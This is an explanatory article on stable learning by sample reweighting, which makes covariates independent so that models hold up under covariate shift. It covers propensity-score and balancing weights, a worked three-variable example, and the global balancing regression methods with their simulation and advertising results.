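# Stable learning by reweighting samples to decorrelate covariates

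## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Stable learning by sample reweighting is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for training models that should stay accurate when later data differ from the training data. Each method gives every training example a weight, which sets how much that example counts, and chooses the weights so that the input variables are independent of one another, or nearly so, in the weighted data. The analyst then fits an ordinary model, such as a linear regression or an image classifier, to the weighted data. Researchers around Peng Cui at Tsinghua University have developed much of this work since 2018.

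*Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard form of the task. An environment is one joint distribution of the covariates (the input variables) and the outcome, such as that of one hospital, period or style of image. The analyst has data from a single environment and wants a model with low error in every environment where someone might plausibly use it. For example, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) trained models of house prices on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on six building periods running up to 2015, in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*.

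The training examples have no labels saying which environment they came from, and no sample from the test distribution is available, not even one without outcomes. Other methods depend on these two kinds of information. According to Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, stable learning instead relies on the structural assumption that the covariates divide into stable and unstable ones.

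### Stable and unstable variables

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate the division with photographs of dogs. If most training images of dogs show them in water, the visual features of dogs and water occur together, and water becomes a good predictor of the label "dog". When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on such pictures, its saliency maps, which mark the regions that most influence a prediction, highlighted the water as well as the dog. Such a classifier is liable to miss a dog on dry land and to label a cat in water as a dog.

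The features of the animal are the stable variables, written S. The features of the water are the unstable variables, V. In an image network a covariate is one dimension of the learned representation, so S and V are groups of such dimensions and not groups of pixels. The formal condition is that in every environment

$$E[Y \mid S=s, V=v] = E[Y \mid S=s] = f(s),$$

where Y is the outcome and f is the same function everywhere. For anyone who already knows S, V adds nothing to the expected outcome. Water predicts "dog" only because water and dog features happen to go together in the training pictures, and that link can weaken or reverse elsewhere. This is a spurious correlation. Some papers, including the one from 2018, call the unstable variables "noisy features".

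Stable variables are often causes of the outcome, but the definition does not require them to be. The 2018 paper gives ears, noses and whiskers as stable features of cats, although whiskers do not cause an animal to be a cat. The minimal stable variable set is the smallest set of covariates that gives the same expected outcome as all covariates together. The analyst does not know in advance which covariates belong to it.

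### Covariate shift and model misspecification

The change between environments that these methods address is covariate shift. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, give the usual definition: the distribution of the covariates changes, while the distribution of the outcome given all the covariates stays the same. In symbols,

$$P_{test}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X)\,P_{train}(Y \mid X).$$

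The share of dogs photographed in water may fall from one dataset to the next, but the correct label for a photo of a dog is still "dog".

Under covariate shift, the expected outcome given all the covariates is the same in every environment, so a model that reproduced it exactly would be correct in all of them, whatever the correlation between S and V. The shift becomes a problem when the model cannot reproduce that expectation or when there are too few data to determine it.

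Model misspecification is the name for the first case: the class of models that the analyst fits, for example linear functions, does not contain the true relation. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, work with an outcome of the form

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + \varepsilon,$$

where g(S) collects curved terms and interactions, and ε is noise. A linear regression leaves g(S) out. Take the simplest situation, a single unstable covariate V with mean zero and no linear correlation with S. With unlimited data, least squares gives it the coefficient

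$$\frac{E[V\,g(S)]}{E[V^2]},$$

although its true coefficient is zero. V serves as a proxy for the missing term. That improves predictions in the training environment and damages them wherever the correlation between V and g(S) has changed sign.

Shen and colleagues treat the part the model omits as a term of bounded size. They show that near-collinearity, an almost exact linear dependence among covariates, can turn even a small misspecification into an arbitrarily large error in the coefficients. This holds even for an infinite sample, so more data of the same kind will not remove the error.

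### What a weight can change

A sample weight is a non-negative number that multiplies one training example's contribution to the loss, and the weights average one. In the formulation of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, the weight is a function w(X) of the covariates only, and it defines a weighted distribution

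$$P_w(X,Y) = w(X)\,P_{train}(X,Y).$$

The weight w depends on X and not on Y, so it cancels out of the distribution of Y given X. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) prove this invariance in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. Reweighting is therefore an artificial covariate shift. It preserves the relation between the outcome and all the covariates together, but it can change the relation between the outcome and a single covariate. For example, giving more weight to the few dogs on dry land can make water useless as a predictor of "dog" without changing what a dog looks like.

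For linear models the weights enter through weighted least squares, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(y_i - \beta^{\top}x_i)^2.$$

Weighted least squares with every weight equal to one is ordinary least squares. An example with weight three affects the fitted coefficients as three identical copies would. If the linear model were correct, the weighted and unweighted versions would estimate the same coefficients, and the unweighted one would generally be more precise. Jiao and colleagues trace this point to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000, which distinguished the benefit of weighting when the model is misspecified from the efficiency of unweighted fitting when it is correct.

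### Weighting towards a known test distribution, and towards independence

Shimodaira's paper also introduced importance weighting, the older use of weights against covariate shift. Each sample's weight is the density ratio, which is the test density of its covariates divided by their training density. The average weighted loss over the training distribution then equals the average loss over the test distribution. If 90% of the dog pictures in training show water and 10% show land, but the split at test time is even, the water pictures get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the land pictures get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The method needs test covariates, because computing these weights requires knowing the proportions at test time, but it doesn't need test outcomes.

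Weighting towards independence replaces the unknown test distribution with one that the analyst can build from the training data. Its target is the distribution in which every covariate keeps its own separate distribution but has no connection with the others. The weight is again a density ratio:

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{train}(x_1)\,P_{train}(x_2)\cdots P_{train}(x_d)}{P_{train}(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_d)}.$$

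An example gains weight when its combination of values is rarer than it would be if those values occurred independently. The weights depend only on the training distribution. In the target distribution the covariates are independent, so V carries no information about S, and using V as a proxy for S does not help a misspecified model. The target is not a forecast of the test data, which will seldom have independent covariates.

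The ratio makes sense only under positivity, which means that every combination of covariate values has positive probability in training. If the training set contains no dogs on dry land, reweighting cannot add them.

Other methods compare several labelled environments. Invariant causal prediction looks for covariates whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them, and invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation on which one predictor is optimal in all of them. These methods learn what is stable from differences between the observed environments, whereas stable learning has only one pooled training set and relies on the assumption about S and V.

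### Three grades of "decorrelated"

Papers in this field use "decorrelated" for conditions of quite different strength.

The weakest is linear decorrelation, which makes every pairwise covariance between covariates zero in the weighted data. Kuang and colleagues aim for this in their 2020 method, Decorrelated Weighted Regression (DWR). Covariance measures only linear association. If S takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and V equals S², their covariance is zero even though S determines V. A linear regression that omits S² would attribute all of its effect on the outcome to V.

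Pairwise independence removes all dependence, linear or nonlinear, between any two covariates. StableNet, the image method of Zhang and colleagues, aims for it. Dependence among three or more covariates can still remain. For example, let S₁ and S₂ be independent fair coin flips with values −1 and 1, and let V be their interaction, S₁S₂. Any two of these three variables are independent, but a linear model that omits the interaction will again attribute its effect to V.

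Mutual independence, where the joint distribution of all covariates is the product of their separate distributions, excludes both cases. Xu and colleagues use this condition in their theory, and weighting by the density ratio above achieves it when the analyst knows the ratio exactly. The condition is stronger than necessary, because the unstable variables as a group only need to be independent of the stable ones as a group. But an analyst who doesn't know which covariates are stable cannot target only that independence, and Zhang and colleagues describe decorrelating all the covariates as the conservative solution.

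*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) notes that one can hardly learn weights for the strongest grade, exact mutual independence, from a finite sample. Weights learned only for the weakest grade, the removal of linear correlation, may also reduce other forms of dependence. In the 2020 simulations, such weights also reduced the correlation between the unstable covariate and the omitted non-linear term.

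### The two-step recipe

Xu and colleagues reduce the procedure to two steps:

1. Learn a weight for each training example from the covariates alone, so that the covariates are as close to independent as possible in the weighted data.
2. Fit the predictive model by minimising the weighted loss, for a linear model by weighted least squares.

The first step adapts balancing weights from causal inference, which make treated and untreated groups comparable. Three binary covariates have only eight combinations of values, so one can work out the weights by hand. Shen and colleagues call this step a "pretreatment" of the data because any standard learning method can follow it. The trained model doesn't need weights to predict new cases.

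Some methods do not separate learning the sample weights from fitting the model. DWR optimises the sample weights and regression coefficients jointly, so the outcomes can influence the weights. StableNet alternates between updating the sample weights and training the network, because its covariates are features that change as the network trains.

### Average error and stability error

To judge the result, the 2018 paper defined two measures over a set of test environments. Average error is the mean of the model's error across them. Stability error is the standard deviation of that error:

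$$\text{Stability error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\text{Error}_e - \text{Average error}\right)^2},$$

where m is the number of environments and Error_e is the error in environment e. For regression the error is usually the root mean squared error.

The task is to make both the average error and the stability error small, because neither is enough alone. A model with errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in four environments has an average error of 0.3 and a stability error of 0.4. A model with an error of 0.3 in all four has the same average error but a stability error of zero. A model with the same high error in every environment also has a stability error of zero, even though its predictions are useless.

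Kuang and colleagues reported both measures in 2020 for a simulation with 2,000 training examples and ten covariates, half of them unstable. The linear model omitted a product of three stable covariates. The correlation between one unstable covariate and the outcome was positive in training and ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across the test environments. Ordinary least squares had an average error of 0.514 and a stability error of 0.090, compared with 0.473 and 0.012 for DWR.

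Both measures count every test environment equally, so they depend on which environments the experimenter includes. In the same simulation, DWR did worse than ordinary least squares where the test correlation resembled the training correlation, because the unstable covariate was a useful proxy there. Its average error was lower because it did better in the environments where the correlation had reversed. An analyst who expects mostly data like the training data, with few reversals, could reasonably prefer ordinary least squares.

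## A worked example small enough to check by hand

This artificial example uses three binary covariates to show in exact numbers how reweighting works and what its drawbacks are. All the figures are calculated from the definitions below, and none comes from an experiment or a published paper.

Two stable covariates, S₁ and S₂, are independent, and each equals +1 or −1 with equal chance. The outcome is

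$$Y = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2,$$

which is 3 when both stable covariates are +1 and −1 in the other three cases. The unstable covariate V equals the product S₁S₂ with probability 0.9 and has the opposite sign otherwise. V has no effect on Y. In a second environment, which the analyst never sees, V equals the product only 10% of the time and everything else stays the same.

The covariates have eight possible combinations, or cells. Each of the four combinations of S₁ and S₂ has probability 0.25 and contains two cells, one for each value of V, with probabilities 0.225 and 0.025.

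| S₁ | S₂ | V | Y | Training probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0.225 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 0.025 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.025 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.225 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.025 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.025 |

Positivity holds because no cell is empty. A training set of 1,000 examples would have about 225 in each common cell and 25 in each rare one.

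### The unweighted regression

Suppose the analyst fits a linear regression on S₁, S₂ and V and leaves out the product S₁S₂. All three covariates have mean zero and variance one, and no two of them are correlated, so each coefficient is simply the average of that covariate times Y. For S₁ and for S₂ this average is 1. For V only the product term contributes: V times S₁S₂ is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, which averages 0.8. The fitted model is

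$$\hat{Y} = S_1 + S_2 + 0.8V.$$

The prediction misses by 0.2 in the common cells and by 1.8 in the rare cells, giving squared errors of 0.04 and 3.24. The mean squared error in training is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. In the second environment the proportions swap, and the error is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, about eight times as large.

More data would not remove V's coefficient. Nor would it help to use the lasso, the usual remedy for superfluous covariates, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients. Here it would shrink all three by the same amount, so a penalty large enough to bring V's coefficient to zero would also reduce those of S₁ and S₂ from 1 to 0.2. In the 2020 simulation of Kuang and colleagues, the lasso also did slightly worse than ordinary least squares, with an average error of 0.516.

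### The weights and the refitted model

If the three covariates were independent and each kept its even split, every cell would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A cell's weight is this target divided by its training probability, which is 0.125/0.225 ≈ 0.556 for the common cells and 0.125/0.025 = 5 for the rare ones. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, as it should be.

For binary covariates, Kuang and colleagues used a slightly different formula in 2018. They weighted each sample by the inverse of its cell's probability, which makes all combinations equally common. Here the weights are 4.44 and 40, and dividing by their average, 8, gives 0.556 and 5 again. The two formulas agree because each covariate splits evenly. If a covariate were +1 in 80% of cases, the inverse probability would also make its split even, whereas the density ratio would leave it at 80%.

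Before weighting, Y equals 3 in 45% of the cases with V = +1 and in 5% of those with V = −1. After weighting, Y equals 3 in 25% of cases for either value of V, so V no longer predicts Y.

Weighted least squares now gives

$$\hat{Y} = S_1 + S_2 + 0 \cdot V.$$

The zero follows from a general theorem by Xu and colleagues. This model's predictions are off by 1 in every cell, so its mean squared error is 1 in both environments.

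| Cells | Training probability of each | Weight | Squared error, unweighted model | Squared error, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four where V = S₁S₂ | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.04 | 1 |
| The four where V = −S₁S₂ | 0.025 | 5 | 3.24 | 1 |

### The price in training accuracy

On data like the training data, the weighted model has an error of 1, compared with 0.36 for the unweighted model. The weighted model does worse because it no longer uses a proxy that matched the missing term S₁S₂ nine times out of ten, and it does not recover the term itself.

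If V equals the product in a share q of the cases in some environment, the unweighted model's mean squared error there is

$$0.04q + 3.24(1-q) = 3.24 - 3.2q.$$

| Share of cases where V = S₁S₂ | Unweighted model | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 0.36 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 1 |

The two models have equal error when q is 70%. At 50%, where V is pure noise, the unweighted model has the larger error, so weighting can help even if the correlation doesn't reverse. The squared error is linear in q, so its average over future environments depends only on the average q. If an analyst expects three environments like the training data for every reversed one, the average q is 70%, and average squared error gives no reason to prefer either model.

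The two models differ more in stability error than in average error. When tested on the training environment and its reversal, the unweighted model has root mean squared errors of 0.60 and 1.71, so its average error is 1.15 and its stability error is 0.78. The weighted model has an average error of 1 and a stability error of zero.

### The price in data

In a sample of 1,000 with exactly 100 rare examples, those 100 carry half of the total weight. The fitted model therefore depends heavily on a small part of the data. The mean squared weight is

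$$0.9 \times 0.556^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2 \approx 2.78,$$

and the effective sample size is 1,000/2.78 = 360. For the purpose of averaging out noise, the weighted sample is worth about as much as 360 equally weighted examples.

Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the coefficient error in which the part due to random noise grows with the square root of the mean squared weight, which is 1.67 here. If Y also contained independent noise with variance 1, and this noise were the only source of error, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.032 with all weights equal to one and about 0.053 with the weights above.

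Reweighting reduces the effective sample size more when the spurious correlation is stronger. If V equalled the product in 99% of training cases, the rare cells would need a weight of about 50, and 1,000 examples would count as only 40. The reduction is therefore largest when a model is most likely to rely on the proxy. It also grows with the number of covariates, even if each dependence is modest.

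This second drawback can occur even where the first does not. Kuang and colleagues also predicted particulate air pollution in ten US states from weather data, training on one state. DWR did worse than the unweighted methods in states whose weather resembled the training state's, which they attributed to the variance that reweighting adds. DWR did better in the states that differed most.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

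The weights above come from the probabilities of complete cells. An analyst who looked only at two covariates at a time would find nothing to correct. Adding up the cells in the first table gives, for S₁ and V,

| | V = +1 | V = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ = +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| S₁ = −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

and the tables for S₂ and V and for S₁ and S₂ are identical. Every pair is exactly independent in the unweighted data. The dependence involves all three covariates at once: someone who knows both S₁ and S₂ can guess V correctly 90% of the time, while someone who knows only one of them can do no better than chance.

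If the features are S₁, S₂ and V, equal weights therefore already meet the targets of both DWR and StableNet, apart from sampling noise, and the coefficient on V would stay at 0.8.

DWR could even make matters worse, because it chooses weights and coefficients together to lower the weighted prediction error. Weights of 1.11 for the common cells and 0 for the rare ones also leave every pair of covariates independent. They reduce the weighted error to zero with a coefficient of 1 on V, but the resulting model has an error of 3.6 in the reversed environment. DWR's limit on the mean squared weight can't exclude these harmful weights without also excluding the useful ones, because their mean square is only 1.11, compared with 2.78 for the useful weights.

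One fix is to add the product S₁S₂ as a fourth column when learning the weights. Its covariance with V is 0.8, which a pairwise method can detect, and weights of 0.556 and 5 bring that covariance to zero. The 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues suggests adding interaction features, and their 2020 paper suggests adding polynomial functions of the covariates. A deep network might also learn a feature resembling the product by itself, and StableNet's loss would then reflect that feature's dependence on V. Methods that estimate the density ratio directly do not need the extra column if their estimator can represent a three-way interaction.

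### Why the benefit depends on misspecification

An analyst who thought of adding S₁S₂ to the weighting step could also add it to the regression. Ordinary least squares on S₁, S₂, S₁S₂ and V, without any weights, gives

$$\hat{Y} = S_1 + S_2 + S_1S_2 + 0 \cdot V,$$

with an error of zero in both environments. V is still strongly correlated with the product, but the model no longer needs a proxy for it. The whole benefit of weighting in this example came from the missing term.

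When the model is correct, weighting has no benefit and can make the estimates less precise. If Y contained noise, the weights would multiply the variance of the estimated coefficients of S₁ and S₂ by 2.78. The estimates for V and S₁S₂ would be just as precise as without weights, because the correlation of 0.8 between V and S₁S₂ already inflates the variance of their unweighted estimates by the same factor.

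Flexible models can come close to this situation even if nobody specifies the right term. Jiao and colleagues cite 2023 work on kernel methods, a flexible family of models, showing that under certain conditions unweighted learning is rate-optimal despite covariate shift. This means that no other method's worst-case error shrinks faster as the sample grows.

With three covariates, an analyst can easily include every interaction. Ten covariates have 45 products of two and 120 products of three, and the term missing from the 2020 simulation was one of those 120. Reweighting is worth considering when the analyst suspects that a term is missing but has too little data to include every candidate.

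An analyst can also use the weighted regression only to select covariates. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues used it to rank ten covariates, kept the top five and trained a small neural network on those. In the example, this procedure would discard V, and a flexible model of S₁ and S₂ alone would predict Y perfectly in both environments, so the loss of training accuracy would disappear. Xu and colleagues kept five covariates because they had built the data with five stable ones, but an analyst with real data would not know how many to keep.

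## From comparing treatment groups to balancing every covariate

The weights in the worked example came from dividing known cell probabilities. In real data, those probabilities are unknown, and each additional binary covariate doubles the number of cells. The techniques for finding weights under these conditions come from causal inference, where statisticians use them to compare people who received a treatment with people who did not.

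### Confounding with a single treatment

In an invented study of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 50% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. Yet only 58% of the treated patients recover, compared with 72% of the untreated, so the drug appears harmful. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

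*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defines the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a unit with covariates x receives the treatment. It proves that among units with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. An analyst can therefore adjust for the score alone instead of every covariate.

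The adjusted difference is a causal effect only under two conditions, which Rosenbaum and Rubin together call strong ignorability. The first condition is that there are no unobserved confounders. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the treatment must be independent of both given the covariates. The second condition is overlap, which means that every unit's probability of receiving the treatment is strictly between zero and one.

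The 1983 paper used the score for matching, for grouping similar units and for regression adjustment. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, credits weighting by the inverse of the score to 2001 work by Keisuke Hirano and Guido Imbens, which they extended with Geert Ridder in 2003. He compares this weighting to the survey practice of weighting respondents by the inverse of their chance of inclusion.

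A treated unit gets the weight 1/e(x) and an untreated unit 1/(1 − e(x)). In the drug study, treated severe cases and untreated mild cases get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the other patients get 1/0.2 = 5. Each weighted group then contains the equivalent of 500 severe and 500 mild cases. The weighted recovery rates are 70% and 60%, and their difference is the true effect of 10 percentage points.

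These weights are closely related to the density ratio for independence. Multiplying each one by the overall share of units with the same treatment status gives

$$\frac{P(t)\,P(x)}{P(t,x)},$$

which makes the treatment independent of the covariates as a group. It doesn't make the covariates independent of one another, and a study with a single treatment has no need for that.

In practice the analyst has to estimate e(x), and errors matter most where e(x) is close to zero or one. To estimate the drug's effect on the patients who received it, for example, the analyst weights only the untreated patients, by e(x)/(1 − e(x)). An untreated patient whose true score is 0.95 but whose estimated score is 0.98 gets a weight of 49 instead of 19. Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, note that even slight misspecification of the propensity model can substantially bias the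 estimated effect. Hainmueller describes researchers repeatedly adjusting the model by hand and checking whether the covariates balance.

### Choosing weights for the balance they produce

Direct balancing skips the propensity model and solves for weights that make the two groups alike. Let γᵢ be the weight of untreated unit i, and let X̄ₜ be the vector of covariate means in the treated group. Entropy balancing requires

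$$\sum_{i:T_i=0}\gamma_i X_i=\bar X_t,\qquad \sum_{i:T_i=0}\gamma_i=1,\qquad \gamma_i\ge 0.$$

Many sets of weights may satisfy these equations. Hainmueller's method uses the set that minimises Σγᵢ log γᵢ, which keeps the weights as close as possible to equal. The analyst can also require equal variances or equal means of products by adding squares and products of covariates as columns.

In the drug study, 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, so severe cases must also get 80% of the total weight among the untreated. Each of the 100 untreated severe cases therefore gets a weight of 0.008, and each of the 400 untreated mild cases gets 0.0005. The weighted recovery rate of the untreated is 48%, against 58% for the treated, so the difference is again 10 percentage points. The ratio between the weights is 16, the same as with the true propensity scores.

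José Zubizarreta proposed a variant in 2015 that minimises the sum of squared weights and allows each covariate mean to miss its target by up to a chosen tolerance. When weights sum to one, the effective sample size is one divided by the sum of their squares, so his method makes the effective sample size as large as the tolerance allows. The 500 untreated patients in the drug study would count as about 154 if their mean severity had to match exactly. Zubizarreta called the results "stable balancing weights", but "stable" describes the weights, not prediction in new environments.

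Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, address studies with more covariates than untreated units, where exact balance is generally impossible. They first fit a penalised linear regression, such as the lasso, to the untreated group. They then choose weights that balance the covariates approximately and apply them to the regression's residuals. If β̂ is the vector of fitted coefficients, their estimate of the average outcome that the treated units would have had without treatment is

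$$\hat\mu_c=\bar X_t\cdot\hat\beta+\sum_{i:T_i=0}\gamma_i\,(Y_i-X_i\cdot\hat\beta).$$

Its error is at most

$$\Big\|\bar X_t-\sum_{i:T_i=0}\gamma_i X_i\Big\|_\infty\,\|\hat\beta-\beta\|_1+\Big|\sum_{i:T_i=0}\gamma_i\varepsilon_i\Big|,$$

where β is the vector of true coefficients and εᵢ is the noise in the outcome of unit i. The first term multiplies the largest remaining imbalance in any covariate by the total error in the coefficients, so the bias is small if both factors are moderately small. The second term is the effect of noise, which grows with the spread of the weights. Athey and colleagues also cap the weights. With 1,000 untreated units, no unit can count for more than ten times the average.

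This guarantee assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the covariates. Matching covariate means removes only linear bias, so a nonlinear term or interaction missing from the model can still distort the comparison. Stable learning adopted the balancing technique for cases where the linear model is wrong, and the error bound does not apply there.

### Treating each covariate in turn as the treatment

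A prediction problem has no designated treatment. The analyst has p covariates, doesn't know which are stable, and wants to isolate the contribution of each. Balancing the data separately for every covariate would take p sets of n weights, and no single regression could use them all.

Kuang and colleagues proposed global balancing in 2018 to solve this problem. Susan Athey was one of the authors, and the method follows directly from her work on a single treatment. With one binary treatment T, the analyst would choose weights W to minimise the squared distance between the weighted covariate means of the two groups:

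$$\left\|\frac{\sum_i W_iT_iX_i}{\sum_i W_iT_i}-\frac{\sum_i W_i(1-T_i)X_i}{\sum_i W_i(1-T_i)}\right\|_2^2.$$

Global balancing lets each binary covariate play the part of T in turn, treats all the others as confounders, and looks for one set of weights that works for every choice. Written out for pairs of covariates, the loss is

$$L_{bal}(W)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\frac{\sum_i W_iX_{ij}X_{ik}}{\sum_i W_iX_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_i W_i(1-X_{ij})X_{ik}}{\sum_i W_i(1-X_{ij})}\right)^2.$$

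Suppose covariate j records whether a picture contains a dog's muzzle and covariate k records whether it contains grass. The term for this pair compares the weighted share of pictures that contain grass in two groups, pictures with a muzzle and pictures without one. It is zero when the two shares are equal.

For binary covariates, the difference inside the brackets equals the weighted covariance of the two covariates divided by the weighted variance of covariate j. The loss is therefore zero exactly when every pairwise covariance is zero. Two binary variables with zero covariance are independent, so a loss of zero means the covariates are pairwise independent, but not necessarily mutually independent.

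The same formula suggests how to handle continuous covariates, which do not divide the data into two groups. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* extends Hainmueller's method to a single continuous treatment, using weights that remove the linear correlations between that treatment and the covariates. DWR removes the covariances among all the covariates at once.

### The full objective and the auto-encoder

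Global Balancing Regression (GBR) adds the balancing loss to a weighted logistic regression, a linear model for a binary outcome. In penalised form it minimises

$$\sum_i W_i\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-2Y_i)X_i\beta}\right)+\lambda_1L_{bal}(W)+\lambda_2\sum_i W_i^2+\lambda_3\sum_j\beta_j^2+\lambda_4\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda_5\Big(\sum_iW_i-1\Big)^2$$

over non-negative weights W and coefficients β. The first term is the weighted prediction loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct outcome. The λ₂ term limits the variance of the weights, and the λ₃ and λ₄ terms keep the coefficients small. The λ₅ term rules out setting every weight to zero, which would otherwise make the prediction loss vanish. The weights here sum to about one and do not average one, but this changes only their scale.

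The algorithm alternates between updating β with W fixed and updating W with β fixed, so the outcomes influence the weights. Causal inference has a tradition of keeping outcomes separate from the weighting. Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023), in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, define the design of a study as everything done before looking at the outcomes, and Hainmueller and Zubizarreta use only the covariates to compute their weights.

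The worked example showed that joint training can lower the prediction loss by discarding the rare examples that contradict a spurious correlation. How much this happens in GBR depends partly on λ₁, which sets the strength of the balancing loss relative to the prediction loss.

Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR) adds an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a shorter code φ(X) and then reconstructs the input from it. With many covariates and few examples, most combinations of values never occur, and Kuang and colleagues argue that balancing is easier in a space with fewer dimensions. DGBR changes the GBR objective in three ways:

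- The logistic regression predicts the outcome from φ(X) instead of X.
- When covariate j plays the part of the treatment, the balancing loss compares the average codes of the other covariates, φ(X₋ⱼ), between the two groups.
- The objective gains a weighted reconstruction error, Σᵢ Wᵢ²‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖², where X̂ᵢ is the reconstructed input, and a penalty on the size of the network's parameters.

The encoder is non-linear, so a code can represent an interaction such as S₁S₂, but minimizing the reconstruction error does not ensure that the encoder will learn the interaction that matters.

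Kuang and colleagues support the compression with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that some mapping to a low-dimensional space approximately preserves the distances between any n points. The lemma does not guarantee that training an auto-encoder will find such a mapping, or that the mapping will keep stable and unstable covariates separate.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem requires overlap for every covariate:

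$$0<P(X_j=1\mid X_{-j})<1\quad\text{for all } j.$$

For binary covariates, this condition amounts to positivity. By the theorem, if the condition holds and the number of covariates is fixed, there are weights that make L_bal tend to zero as the sample grows. For example, each sample can be weighted by the inverse of its cell's probability.

With the inverse cell frequencies as weights, and every cell present in the sample, the covariates are mutually independent in the weighted data. It follows that the unstable covariates carry no information about the outcome:

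$$P(Y\mid V=v)=E_S\big[P(Y\mid S,V=v)\mid V=v\big]=E_S\big[P(Y\mid S)\big]=P(Y).$$

The second equality relies on the independence of S and V and on the stability assumption that V adds no information about Y once S is known. Kuang and colleagues conclude that, with enough data, GBR should learn the stable relation between S and Y.

The theorem does not fully justify the algorithm, because weights other than the inverse cell probabilities can also bring the balancing loss L_bal to zero. In the worked example, which satisfies both overlap and the stability assumption, equal weights already do this and also have the smallest variance penalty. GBR's objective therefore does not favor the weights that would stop V from predicting the outcome.

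Sample size is a further obstacle. Twenty binary covariates have 1,048,576 combinations, and the largest training sets in the 2018 simulations had 4,000 examples, enough to fill at most 0.4% of them. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a strong assumption and that exact weights are unavailable when p is large. They therefore also derive a bound on the prediction error under approximate balance, which contains the extra term

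$$2\,\max_{x,f}E[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid x]\;\sum_x|\epsilon_x|,$$

where ℓ is the prediction loss and εₓ is the difference between the weighted probability of combination x and the product of its separate probabilities.

The bound correctly identifies imbalance as a source of error, but it is too loose to be useful at these sample sizes. If each of twenty covariates splits evenly after weighting, 4,000 examples leave at least 99.6% of the target distribution in empty cells. The sum of the |εₓ| is then about 1.99 out of a possible 2. This makes the extra term almost four times the largest expected loss that any allowed model could have, so the bound is weaker than the obvious guarantee that the loss can't exceed that maximum. Evidence that the method works with many covariates has to come from experiments.

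### Simulations and an advertising campaign

The simulations used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 training examples and 20, 40 or 80 binary covariates, 40% of them stable. The outcome depended on some stable covariates directly and on others through products of neighbouring pairs. The stable and unstable covariates were independent in one setting, the stable ones caused the unstable ones in another, and the unstable ones caused the stable ones in a third.

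Kuang and colleagues created environments by biased selection. They kept an example with probability r if its unstable covariates matched the outcome and with probability 1 − r if not. They trained on data with r = 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 and tested across a range of r values. GBR's error varied less across the test sets than ordinary logistic regression's, and DGBR's varied less than that of an auto-encoder combined with unweighted logistic regression. DGBR was the most accurate and most stable method overall, and its advantage was largest when the training set was small.

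Selecting examples on the outcome breaks the stability assumption, as noted in the 2018 paper. After such selection, V helps to predict Y even among examples with the same S, wherever S does not fully determine Y. Weights that depend only on the covariates cannot remove this dependence. In another simulation, Kuang and colleagues selected examples by whether V matched a combination of the stable covariates, which preserves the assumption. The methods ranked in the same order, so the advantage in the simulations doesn't depend on selecting on the outcome.

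The real data came from a WeChat advertising campaign for handbags, with 14,891 "like" and 93,108 "dislike" responses. The covariates described users' demographics, number of friends, device and account settings. To make overlap more plausible, the researchers kept only covariates present in 20% to 80% of users, but some combinations of values can still be missing.

They trained on users aged 20 to 29 and tested on four age groups. DGBR matched the unweighted methods among users in their twenties and had lower errors in the three older groups, but its stability error was higher than the competing methods'. Kuang and colleagues attributed this to differences between the age groups in the overall share of likes. When they resampled the test data to equalize this share across groups, DGBR also had the lower stability error. An advertiser could not make that correction before knowing how the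 new users had responded, so the uncorrected result is closer to actual use.

### The parallel method for images

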